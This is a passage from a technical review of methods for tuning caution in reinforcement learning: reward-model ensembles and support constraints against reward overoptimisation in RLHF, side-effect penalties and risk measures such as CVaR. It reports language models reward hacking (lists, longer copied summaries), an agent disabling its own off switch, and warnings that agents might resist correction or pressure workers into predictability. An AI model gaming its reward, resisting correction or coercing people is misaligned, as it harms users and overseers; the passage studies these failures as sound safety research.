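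Rudner and colleagues replaced the reference policy's network with a Gaussian process, whose standard deviation rises away from the data, and report much better results on walking and hand-manipulation tasks. But this gives the agent the most freedom in unfamiliar states, which Cohen and colleagues consider dangerous. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Rudner and colleagues use the reference policy to speed up learning from a reward they trust, whereas Cohen and colleagues use it to contain an agent whose reward may be wrong. When both the reward and the reference policy are outside their data, as is likely in RLHF, loosening the penalty means relying on the reward, and tightening it means relying on the reference policy. The pessimistic imitator avoids this choice by asking a person.

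### Ensembles of reward models

A more direct approach is to estimate how uncertain the reward itself is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models R₁ to R_k on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean of all R_i(x,y);
- the worst case, min R_i(x,y);
- the uncertainty-weighted reward, which is the mean minus κ × the variance of the R_i(x,y).

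Here κ multiplies the ensemble's variance, and the KL penalty has its own coefficient. The table shows five models' scores for three invented responses, with κ = 0.5. Only response A is good.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary and good | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B: bad, and the models disagree | 5, 1, 4, 0, 5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
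| C: bad, and the models agree | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Both cautious rules rank A above B, and the mean does not. All three rank C first.

The uncertainty-weighted reward depends on the scale of the scores. At κ = 0.2, B would get 2.1 and beat A. If every score doubled, the variance would quadruple, and B would get 2.5 against A's 4.0. So the same κ can give different rankings for two reward models that differ only in their units. The worst case has no coefficient, but like MOPO's maximum, it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows.

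Coste and colleagues used the same kind of test as the 2022 overoptimisation paper, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the main proxy models had 44 million. In some tests, the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

One optimisation method was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n up to 12,500, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules improved the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

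Under PPO the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but removing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Without an ensemble, preventing overoptimisation took a KL coefficient of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of the uncertainty coefficient worked, and that results changed little between ensembles of four and five models.

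### Errors that every member shares

A few months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable view using real human preferences. They suspected that models which differ only in their last stage of training are too alike, so they also trained the underlying language model from scratch five times with different seeds. They then trained five reward models from each, making 25 for each task and model size.

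The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed once optimisation produced responses unlike that data. When two models with different initial training each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for answers from a helpful assistant. So a reward model's accuracy on held-out data does not show how it will behave when a policy trains against it.

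Another obstacle is that preference data determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Each model's scores for a prompt can therefore all be shifted by a different arbitrary constant, which makes the lowest score across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Without such a step, the scores in an ensemble can differ even when the models agree on how the responses compare.

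On the summaries, when a single reward model chose the best of many responses, its choice beat the reference policy's response 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble of models that differed only in the last stage of training, and to 90 per cent with an ensemble that varied the initial training. These figures are for the largest reward models, with each ensemble's scores combined by a plain mean and a still larger reward model as the judge. The mean usually did as well as the more cautious rules or better, so most of the gain probably came from averaging more varied models, not from penalising disagreement.

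Ensembles did not prevent several forms of reward hacking, because every member made the same mistake:

- About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, roughly half were lists, both with the full ensemble and with three of its members used alone.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied about twice as much from the original.
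- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

These are cases of response C in the table. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the data they can all extrapolate in the same way, so they disagree little where disagreement would be most useful. A KL penalty does little to prevent such a shift either. If the reference policy writes a list 8 per cent of the time, a policy that writes lists half the time diverges from it by only about 0.6 nats.

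### Measuring distance from the data with one model

An ensemble also multiplies memory and computing costs. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate uncertainty from a single reward model. Its last layer turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers e(x,y), the *embedding*, and multiplies these by fixed weights to get the reward. The uncertainty score is

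b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M adds up the products e eᵀ over the preference data, plus a small constant. The score is low for embeddings like those in the data and high for unfamiliar ones. It has the same form as the βσ(x) of a Gaussian process, with b as the multiplier, and it shares the weakness that b is hard to know. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network.

Zhang and colleagues also apply the caution to the policy as a whole. The worst-case rule can use a different reward model for each response. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of final weights within the radius b that gives the policy the lowest average reward. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response, and report that it reduced overoptimisation on two standard datasets. A developer still has to choose b and a KL coefficient. The score also depends on the embedding, so if the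 network represents a flawed response much like a good one, the method will treat the flawed response as familiar.

### Staying where the reward model has data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) check whether each token is plausible given the reward model's training data. They add a second output to the reward model to predict the next token in that data. A token counts as *supported* if its predicted probability is above a threshold, and a response counts as supported if all its tokens are.

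To check that this separates reliable from unreliable rewards, they collected responses from three ordinary PPO runs and compared the proxy's rankings with a gold model's. On supported responses, the proxy matched the gold model 71.6 to 75.9 per cent of the time, about as often as on its test set. On unsupported responses, it matched only 58.1 to 62.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The share of unsupported responses rose as training continued.

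Their algorithm, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), replaces the estimated value of any unsupported token with a very low constant and leaves the other values unchanged. This resembles the halting state used by Kidambi and colleagues. If the set of supported tokens is known exactly, BSPO improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens.

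In tests with a gold model of 8 billion parameters, BSPO reached a higher gold reward than PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and ensembles of four reward models with either cautious rule. It also kept improving at divergences where the KL penalty had already led to overoptimisation. This is probably because the region around the reference policy only partly overlaps with the region where the reward model is reliable. A KL penalty strict enough to keep the policy inside both regions rules out good responses that the reward model could have scored correctly.

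Dai and colleagues also trained on real preference data and asked GPT-4o to compare the results. The table shows win rates against the starting model and Elo scores, which rate each version by its wins and losses against the others.

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps | Elo after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% | 1164 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% | 1195 |
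| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% | 1254 |

The starting model had an Elo score of 1178, so PPO made it worse. The worst-case ensemble avoided this decline but gained little. BSPO beat the ensemble 56.8 per cent of the time in a direct comparison, a modest lead that depends on one language model's judgement.

Dai and colleagues still set several numbers by hand. The support threshold was 0.0001, the value of an unsupported token was −15, and the weight of next-token prediction in training the reward model was 0.01. The published algorithm also keeps a KL penalty with its own coefficient. They used the same three values for proxy models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the values carry over. The −15 only has to be lower than any value the policy could otherwise earn, so it should be easier to choose than a weight that trades off reward against uncertainty.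 The threshold matters more, because it determines which responses count as familiar.

The next-token predictor is an imitator, so it may share the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe. After a few empty turns, another is a likely continuation and would probably pass the test. The test also checks each token separately, not how often a pattern occurs. In Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data, 8 per cent of answers were lists, far above a threshold of 0.0001, so a policy could write nothing but lists and still count as supported.

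## Can a penalty on side effects be scaled by uncertainty or stakes?

The methods for language models restrain a policy where its reward is unreliable. A reward can also fail by leaving something out. Suppose designers reward a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly, but the reward doesn't account for a vase on the shortest path. The robot may correctly predict that the vase will break and walk into it anyway. An impact penalty lowers the robot's reward for such damage without requiring designers to list everything that might break.

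Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − κ × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, and d measures how far the first deviates from the second. (The paper writes β for κ.) The task reward has to tell intended effects from side effects, because making an omelette also requires breaking something. If breaking the vase saves 1 unit of reward, breaking the eggs earns 50, and each has a deviation of 0.1, then any κ between 10 and 500 protects the vase and allows the omelette. But if the vase is a priceless heirloom and breaking it also earns 50, no κ can separate the two cases.

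### Measuring a side effect

*Relative reachability* measures how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there, falls as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if no route exists. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max{R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0},

where the sum runs over all |S| states y. *Attainable utility*, the measure behind attainable utility preservation, uses a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions instead of states:

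d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) × Σ_i |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|,

where V_i(s) is the most reward of type i that the agent could collect starting from s. Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility in this form also counts gains.

The designer must also choose the baseline, and each obvious choice can cause trouble. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt to stop anyone eating it. The baseline can instead be the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a second world, an agent with this baseline earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

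A *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, avoided both problems, but it fails where doing nothing is dangerous. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline performed almost perfectly in the sushi, vase and box-pushing worlds. But for each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight values of κ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. Someone who could score every side effect this way could put the scores into the reward and would not need the penalty.

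### One weight across several tasks

The experiments in *SafeLife 1.0* show what happens when a single penalty weight is used for several tasks. SafeLife is a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Agents create or remove patterns to score points, and the safety test is whether they damage green patterns that do not affect their score. Some boards also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells. Wainwright and Eckersley penalized the agent by κ for every cell that differed from its starting state, excluding the goals and the agent's own cell.

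The table shows results for removing patterns. Task scores are shares of the possible maximum, and higher damage figures are worse. Random variation alone produces a yellow figure of about 0.1.

| κ | Static board: task | Static board: damage to green | Spawners: task | Spawners: damage to green | Spawners: disruption of yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
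| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On the static board, κ = 1 reduced the damage by about 30 per cent with little loss of performance. With spawners, the same value cut the agent's score by more than half. The agent also did more damage to the yellow patterns, because the penalty counted every new cell as a deviation and the agent destroyed the growth to keep the board near its starting state. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, κ = 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 per cent to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage to green patterns.

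These results are from 2019 and concern a deliberately simple penalty, which Wainwright and Eckersley did not expect to work on changing boards. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. The agent completed the tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead, so much of the earlier failure probably came from the crude measure of deviation. But the method still uses one global weight on the penalty.

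More recent work gives little sign of a replacement for these designs. The discussion of side effects in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites methods from 2017 to 2020. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises broken rules instead of side effects, describes the extreme case of too much weight on the penalty. Agents trained on the penalty alone did nothing useful in any run.

### Weighting states by what could be lost

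Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so it depends on how many options an action closes and not on what they are worth. Suppose a world has a number of vases, each either whole or broken, and the agent can reach every combination. Breaking one vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach. If journey times do not matter, the deviation is 0.5, whether the vase is an heirloom or a cheap one. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75 and breaking ten raises it to 0.999, so the first vase adds more to the deviation than the next nine together.

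Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state y its own weight w_y, because people value the reachability of some states much more than others. The penalty would then be large where the stakes are high, and κ could stay the same. They propose learning the weights from human feedback but did not test the idea.

Weights on whole states would capture stakes only roughly. Suppose the world contains an heirloom and a mug, and states with the heirloom whole get nine times the weight of states with it broken. The penalty for breaking the heirloom rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty for breaking the mug stays at 0.5, although the mug matters little, because the measure counts every state with a whole mug as lost even though the same state with a broken mug is almost as good and can still be reached.

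*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a penalty based on value instead of reachability. The agent estimates the value of an action in imagined situations and is penalized only if the action is worse than doing nothing. This addresses the mug problem, but the penalty's size depends on the value estimates. If a model learns these estimates from human judgements, it may have the same blind spots as RLHF reward models.

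### Uncertainty about future tasks

Instead of asking people to value every state, a designer can ask why side effects matter at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A broken vase rules out any future task that needs it. Their agent therefore earns an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks:

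κ × D(s) × Σ_i F(i) V_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. V_i(s) is γⁿ if the agent could complete that task in n steps, and 0 if it could not complete it at all. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. At γ = 0.95, a task 10 steps away contributes 0.60 to the sum, multiplied by its probability.

This reward alone would encourage the agent to take the sushi away from the customer, since some future tasks might need it. To prevent this, a second, hypothetical agent follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. The real agent earns credit for a future task only to the extent that the hypothetical one could also complete it. In a deterministic world, this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, with F(i) in the role of the weights w_y, and so provides a justification for the older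 measure.

Krakovna and colleagues make F uniform, so every state is equally likely to be the next goal. They suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback but leave that to future work. The designer also has to supply the baseline policy, and the best choice is unclear. The 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline, but the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. For example, if an agent opens a door to leave the house and the wind will knock over a vase unless the door is closed, a stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close it.

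The researchers set κ to the highest value that still lets the agent complete its current task. This improves on the 2018 tuning because nobody has to score side effects, but it still produces one value per environment, chosen from a range of 0.3 to 1,000. If the agent can complete the task only by causing harm, the rule sets κ low enough that the agent causes it.

The table shows the average number of side effects per episode. For the sushi world, it shows how often the agent interfered with the dish. In the last two worlds, the agent collects two or three coins with boxes in the way.

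| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact values, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

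With exact values and a baseline, the method worked in every world small enough to calculate those values. Estimating the values with a neural network allowed the method to run in larger worlds, but about a third of the side effects remained in the three-coin world.

### Deriving the weight from the chance of a correction

A related approach also explains what κ could mean. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, imagine an agent that does not know the true reward but has a probability distribution over the possibilities. At every step there is a probability p that a person reveals the true reward, and from then on the agent optimises it. Until then, the best policy maximises a mixture of two terms at each state s:

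(1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average value of s once the true reward is known).

Dividing by 1 − p and subtracting the value that the agent would have had under a baseline policy gives the familiar form, a reward minus a penalty for lost options, with

κ = p/(1 − p).

If the agent expects a correction after 100 steps on average, p is 0.01 and κ is about 0.01. For 10 steps, κ is about 0.11, and for two steps it is 1. An agent that nobody will correct has κ = 0, since it has no use for the options it keeps open. Keeping options open also has value in Bayesian decision theory more generally.

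The penalty then varies from state to state with how much an action reduces the value of the rewards that might be true. κ is still one number, but p has units a designer can reason about. The designer also has to supply the distribution over rewards, which Turner and colleagues describe as hard to specify in practice. If that distribution leaves out something people care about, the penalty won't protect it.

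The derivation does not quite justify existing penalties. The baseline in this formula does not affect the agent's decisions, because the agent cannot change the amount subtracted. The formula also rewards the agent for any increase in its own options, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises increases. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded this way might prevent people from correcting it. They have not derived any existing method as a solution to their problem, and they call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

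Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in two small grid worlds, with a correction after 10 of the 20 steps. They drew 1,000 random reward functions as the possible true reward and compared the agent with one that had no penalty. In a world where a box could get stuck in a corner, the agent with the penalty did better on 78 per cent of the reward functions. In a world where the agent could bump into a person, it did better on only 49 per cent, and they do not know why the results differed. The tests support the idea of preserving options but not the formula for κ, because the agent used κ = 0.01 from earlier work instead of a value derived from p.

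### Treating the written reward as evidence

In the delayed-correction model, someone has to supply the distribution over true rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers this distribution from the proxy reward and the environment the designer wrote that reward for. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, and tests it on grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which the tests did not include.

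1. Assume that the designer tends to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability of choosing a given proxy is proportional to exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour it produces there).
2. Use Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution over the true reward. Since the training environment had no lava, the proxy is no evidence about lava, and the uncertainty about it stays as wide as in the prior.
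3. Draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the path whose worst outcome across the sample is best.

Suppose three sampled reward functions assign grass −0.20, −0.25 and −0.30, and lava 5, 0 and −5. Lava averages 0, so an agent that maximised the average would prefer it to grass. A cautious agent that compares the worst cases, −0.30 for grass and −5 for lava, walks around the lava. Its penalty therefore varies by state without a separate κ, much like the worst-case rule for reward-model ensembles. Unlike the members of an ensemble, the samples differ by design on anything the training environment could not reveal.

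In simulated grid worlds, the agent avoided lava even when its inputs were raw sensor readings with no label for lava. It did worse when the designer based the proxy reward on a classifier that sorted the terrain into grass, dirt and target. The agent considered only rewards linear in the sensor readings, but the classifier's labels depend on those readings non-linearly, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about it.

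The method needs β, the prior, the training environment and the number of samples to be supplied from outside. Here β measures trust in the designer and is not the conservatism coefficient. A higher β makes the agent surer of rewards that the training environment can test, so it acts less cautiously about them. The number of samples matters because a larger sample tends to contain a worse worst case.

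The agent also needs a reference point, because the worst case depends on what counts as zero. If one action has a value of zero under every sampled reward, the agent will choose it over any action that is negative under even one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing with typical behaviour in training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

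With this approach, the agent also avoids good surprises, walking around an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that it will need to ask the designer questions. Krakovna and colleagues note that the approach assumes the proxy is right for the training environment, so it can't correct a reward that was already wrong there. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other ways to turn the distribution into cautious behaviour, so the designer also has to decide how to measure risk.

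### Uncertainty about the agent's own effects

An agent can also be unsure how much it will change. In that case a penalty could include a margin for error:

κ × (estimated deviation + c × uncertainty about the deviation).

Suppose two actions each have an estimated deviation of 0.1, with an uncertainty of 0.02 for one and 0.5 for the other. If the penalty adds c times the uncertainty to each estimate, then with c = 2 the deviations become 0.14 and 1.1. The designer has to supply an estimator for the uncertainty and choose a second coefficient, c.

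This remains a proposal. Neither the future-tasks method nor attainable utility preservation makes any such allowance, although both use learned values in larger worlds. The closest thing to a test happened incidentally in the 2018 experiments. The agent at first assumed that no state could be reached from any other, then learned from experience which ones could. It therefore treated a newly discovered state as a dead end, with a high penalty, until it found a way out. This made it cautious about unfamiliar effects, but the researchers did not study that caution separately.

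Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, warns of a danger in penalising uncertainty. His example is an agent that runs a car factory and is penalised when the predicted standard deviation of its output is too high. The penalty is useful in that it leads the agent to gather information and avoid gambles, but it also gives the agent a reason to make people more predictable, because they are a source of uncertainty too.

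Suppose the factory makes 100 cars a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, partly because workers choose their own shifts. Fixed shifts would lower the average to 99 and the standard deviation to 2. If the agent maximises the average minus κ times the standard deviation, imposing fixed shifts raises its score by 8κ − 1. The agent will therefore impose them whenever κ is above 1/8, and its incentive to do so grows as the designer raises κ to make it more cautious.

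This can happen because an agent acting in the world can change what it is uncertain about. It cannot happen in the same way in offline learning, where the data are fixed and the agent can only avoid uncertain situations. Penalising only epistemic uncertainty would remove the reward for making workers' behaviour less random, but the agent could still gain by watching them more closely.

Holtman notes that road engineers also make drivers more predictable, and that the risk lies in how much pressure the agent applies. His design lets people change the agent's reward through an input terminal, and the agent has no incentive to influence how they use it. People could therefore weaken the penalty if the pressure became incompatible with human freedom or dignity. He does not test this argument, and the remedy depends on people noticing the pressure in time.

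An impact penalty might help if it also penalized the agent for gaining control. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments included a world in which the agent could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was doing nothing from the start, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change, including gains, left it alone. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people want, which makes κ harder to choose.

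## Do risk-sensitive objectives adjust caution by themselves?

Holtman's car-factory agent maximises its average output minus κ times the standard deviation. This is a *risk-sensitive* objective, which scores an action by both the average and the spread of its possible outcomes. An action with a wider spread or a worse tail automatically scores lower, so the designer doesn't need a separate uncertainty penalty. But the designer still has to decide how much bad outcomes count, usually with a single number that applies in every state.

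### Two measures of risk

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of a random return Z at level α is the average of the worst α share of its outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. A smaller α therefore means more caution, the opposite of κ. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a formula that also works when Z takes only a few values:

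CVaR_α(Z) = max over ν of {ν − E[max(ν − Z, 0)]/α}.

The best ν is the cut-off between the worst α share and the rest, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it.

The *entropic risk measure* uses an exponential to give large losses extra weight:

ERM_κ(Z) = −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κZ)].

It approaches the average as κ approaches 0 and the worst outcome as κ grows.

If Z follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the entropic measure equals m − (κ/2)σ² and the CVaR equals m − c(α)σ. The multiplier c(α) is 0.20 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. Both measures have the familiar form of an estimated value minus a coefficient times an uncertainty score, but here the score comes from the agent's own predictions of what will happen.

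### A gamble against a sure gain

Suppose an agent can take a sure gain of 0.4 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 5 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.7 on average. For α of at least 0.05, the worst α share contains every loss, plus enough wins to fill the rest, so

CVaR_α = [0.05 × (−5) + (α − 0.05) × 1]/α = 1 − 0.3/α.

| α | CVaR of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Gamble |
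| 0.75 | 0.6 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Indifferent |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | Sure gain |
| 0.1 | −2 | Sure gain |
| 0.05 | −5 | Sure gain |

The choice flips at α = 0.5. Under the entropic measure it flips at a κ of about 0.23.

A fixed α adapts to the stakes. If the gamble's possible loss is L instead of 5, the choice flips at α = (1 + L)/12, so an agent with α = 0.5 accepts the gamble when L is below 5 and refuses it above 5. α also has no units. If every payoff were ten times larger, the choice would still flip at α = 0.5, but the entropic κ at the flip would fall to 0.023. Unlike a value of κ, a value of α can therefore carry over between tasks with different reward scales.

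But the example doesn't show which α is right. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) reports that in problems like driving and navigation, where moving toward the goal also means moving toward danger, intermediate values of α trade off collisions against how often the agent reaches its goal. It attributes the outcome to the user's choice of α. Human behaviour doesn't show which α is right either. Gagne and Dayan fitted an α to each of 792 people playing a simple game for small rewards. The risk-sensitive model fitted 40.2 per cent of them better, many with an α below 0.2, and a model using the ordinary average fitted the rest better.

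### Bad luck and a wrong model

CVaR can only guard against outcomes that the model predicts. If the gamble's probability of loss is p, its CVaR is 1 − 6p/α when α is at least p. An agent that has never seen a loss may estimate p as 0, and the gamble then scores 1 at every α.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares two ways of applying CVaR in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and is better on average than a long detour, but about 27 per cent of drives along it end in a crash. If the cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10 per cent of the time, so ten observations of one cell would include no crash about 35 per cent of the time. An agent that applied CVaR to a single best-fitting model was unsafe until it had enough observations of the hazard. One that applied CVaR to a *credal set*, a set of plausible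 models, avoided the short route throughout.

Another remedy is to apply the risk measure to the posterior, the agent's probability distribution over possible models after seeing the data. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) separates two objectives. The first takes a single known model and guards against bad luck (aleatoric uncertainty). The second averages over luck within each model and guards against the true model being a bad one (epistemic uncertainty). An agent can also combine both kinds of uncertainty by drawing a model from the posterior, drawing an outcome from that model, and applying the risk measure to the resulting distribution of outcomes.

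These objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent knows that gamble A loses 5 per cent of the time. There is an 80 per cent chance that gamble B never loses and a 20 per cent chance that it loses 25 per cent of the time. Both gambles have an overall 5 per cent chance of a loss. The table uses α = 0.3.

| Risk measure applied to | Gamble A, known odds | Gamble B, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
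| Both kinds of uncertainty, pooled | 0 | 0 |
| The model only | 0.7 | 0 |

When the alternative is a sure gain of 0.4, the pooled agent refuses both gambles. The agent that guards only against a wrong model accepts A and refuses B, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Whether refusing A is a mistake depends on how often the choice comes up. Over 1,000 plays, A would return about 700 with a standard deviation of about 41, while the sure gain would return 400. A's randomness is almost harmless here because the losses average out. Repetition does not correct a wrong model, so B has a 20 per cent chance of returning about −500. But if the agent plays only once and cannot recover from a loss, refusing A may be right.

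More data also reduces only one of the two kinds of caution. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the posterior over what happens after each action, and finds that the resulting correction shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits roughly halve it. A deduction for chance, such as the 0.3/α above, stays the same however much data the agent collects.

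### One risk measure for both

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, pooled the two kinds of uncertainty on purpose. Their offline method, 1R2R, has the same kind of ensemble as MOPO but subtracts nothing from the reward. Instead it makes the model's predictions unlucky:

1. At each step of a rollout, draw ten candidate next states from the ensemble's combined predictions.
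2. Rank the candidates by estimated value and keep the worst α share. At α = 0.9 this drops the best candidate, and at α = 0.5 it drops the best five.
3. Pick the next state at random from those that remain.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of half real and half generated records.

Dropping the best has almost no effect when the networks agree and predict little noise, because the ten candidates are nearly the same. When the networks disagree, the remaining candidates are much worse than average, so the policy learns to avoid those situations.

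Suppose that each network predicts a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A, that the networks' means have a spread of σ_E, and that value changes by K per unit of the next state. Rigter and colleagues show that the deduction is then

c(α) × |K| × √(σ_E² + σ_A²).

This treats a familiar but noisy action exactly like a predictable but unfamiliar one. It also makes an agent in a noisy world less sensitive to how unfamiliar an action is. If σ_A is 0, raising σ_E from 0 to 0.5 accounts for the whole deduction, but if σ_A is 1, the same increase makes the deduction only 12 per cent larger.

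On the standard D4RL robot tasks, which are deterministic, 1R2R was competitive but not the best. With data from a mediocre policy, it scored 74.5 on halfcheetah, 80.2 on hopper and 63.9 on walker2d, compared with 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9 for RAMBO, a model-based method with no risk measure. When Rigter and colleagues turned off the selection of bad outcomes, training became unstable on several datasets, so the risk measure was preventing the policy from exploiting the model.

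They also built two tasks with random outcomes. In one, the agent must exchange a sum of money before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it chooses drug doses for a simulated HIV patient. The table shows the average score in the worst 10 per cent of runs and over all runs, where an expert policy scores 100. CODAC is an earlier risk-sensitive method.

| Method | Currency: worst 10% | Currency: all runs | HIV: worst 10% | HIV: all runs |
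|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without the risk measure | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

On the currency task, the risk measure doubled the score in the worst runs and reduced the overall average by about a fifth. On the HIV task, RAMBO did about as well without a risk measure.

1R2R had mixed results on robots that random forces pushed around. The researchers describe it as the best method on two of the three kinds of data, but the averages support this for only one. Averaged over four tasks, its score in the worst 10 per cent of runs was 42.9 on data recorded during training, against 31.5 for CQL. It scored 31.2 against CQL's 36.8 on data from a mediocre policy, and 36.6 against 58.9 on data that included expert runs.

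No single α suited every dataset. Rigter and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with rollouts of one or five steps, and kept the settings that performed best in the real environment. For the 12 ordinary datasets, they chose 0.9 for nine, 0.7 for two and 0.5 for one. Since α controls both how far the policy strays from the data and how strongly it avoids risk due to chance, the right value for one may be wrong for the other. They suggest using a separate risk measure for each kind of uncertainty, which would replace one coefficient with two.

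Later work begins to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises offline methods for conflating the two, and bases its caution on sets of plausible Q-values that represent epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) computes a CVaR from each member of an ensemble. It scores epistemic uncertainty by the variance between members and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread within the bad tail, then uses both scores to decide when the agent should ask an expert.

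### Plans that the agent later rejects

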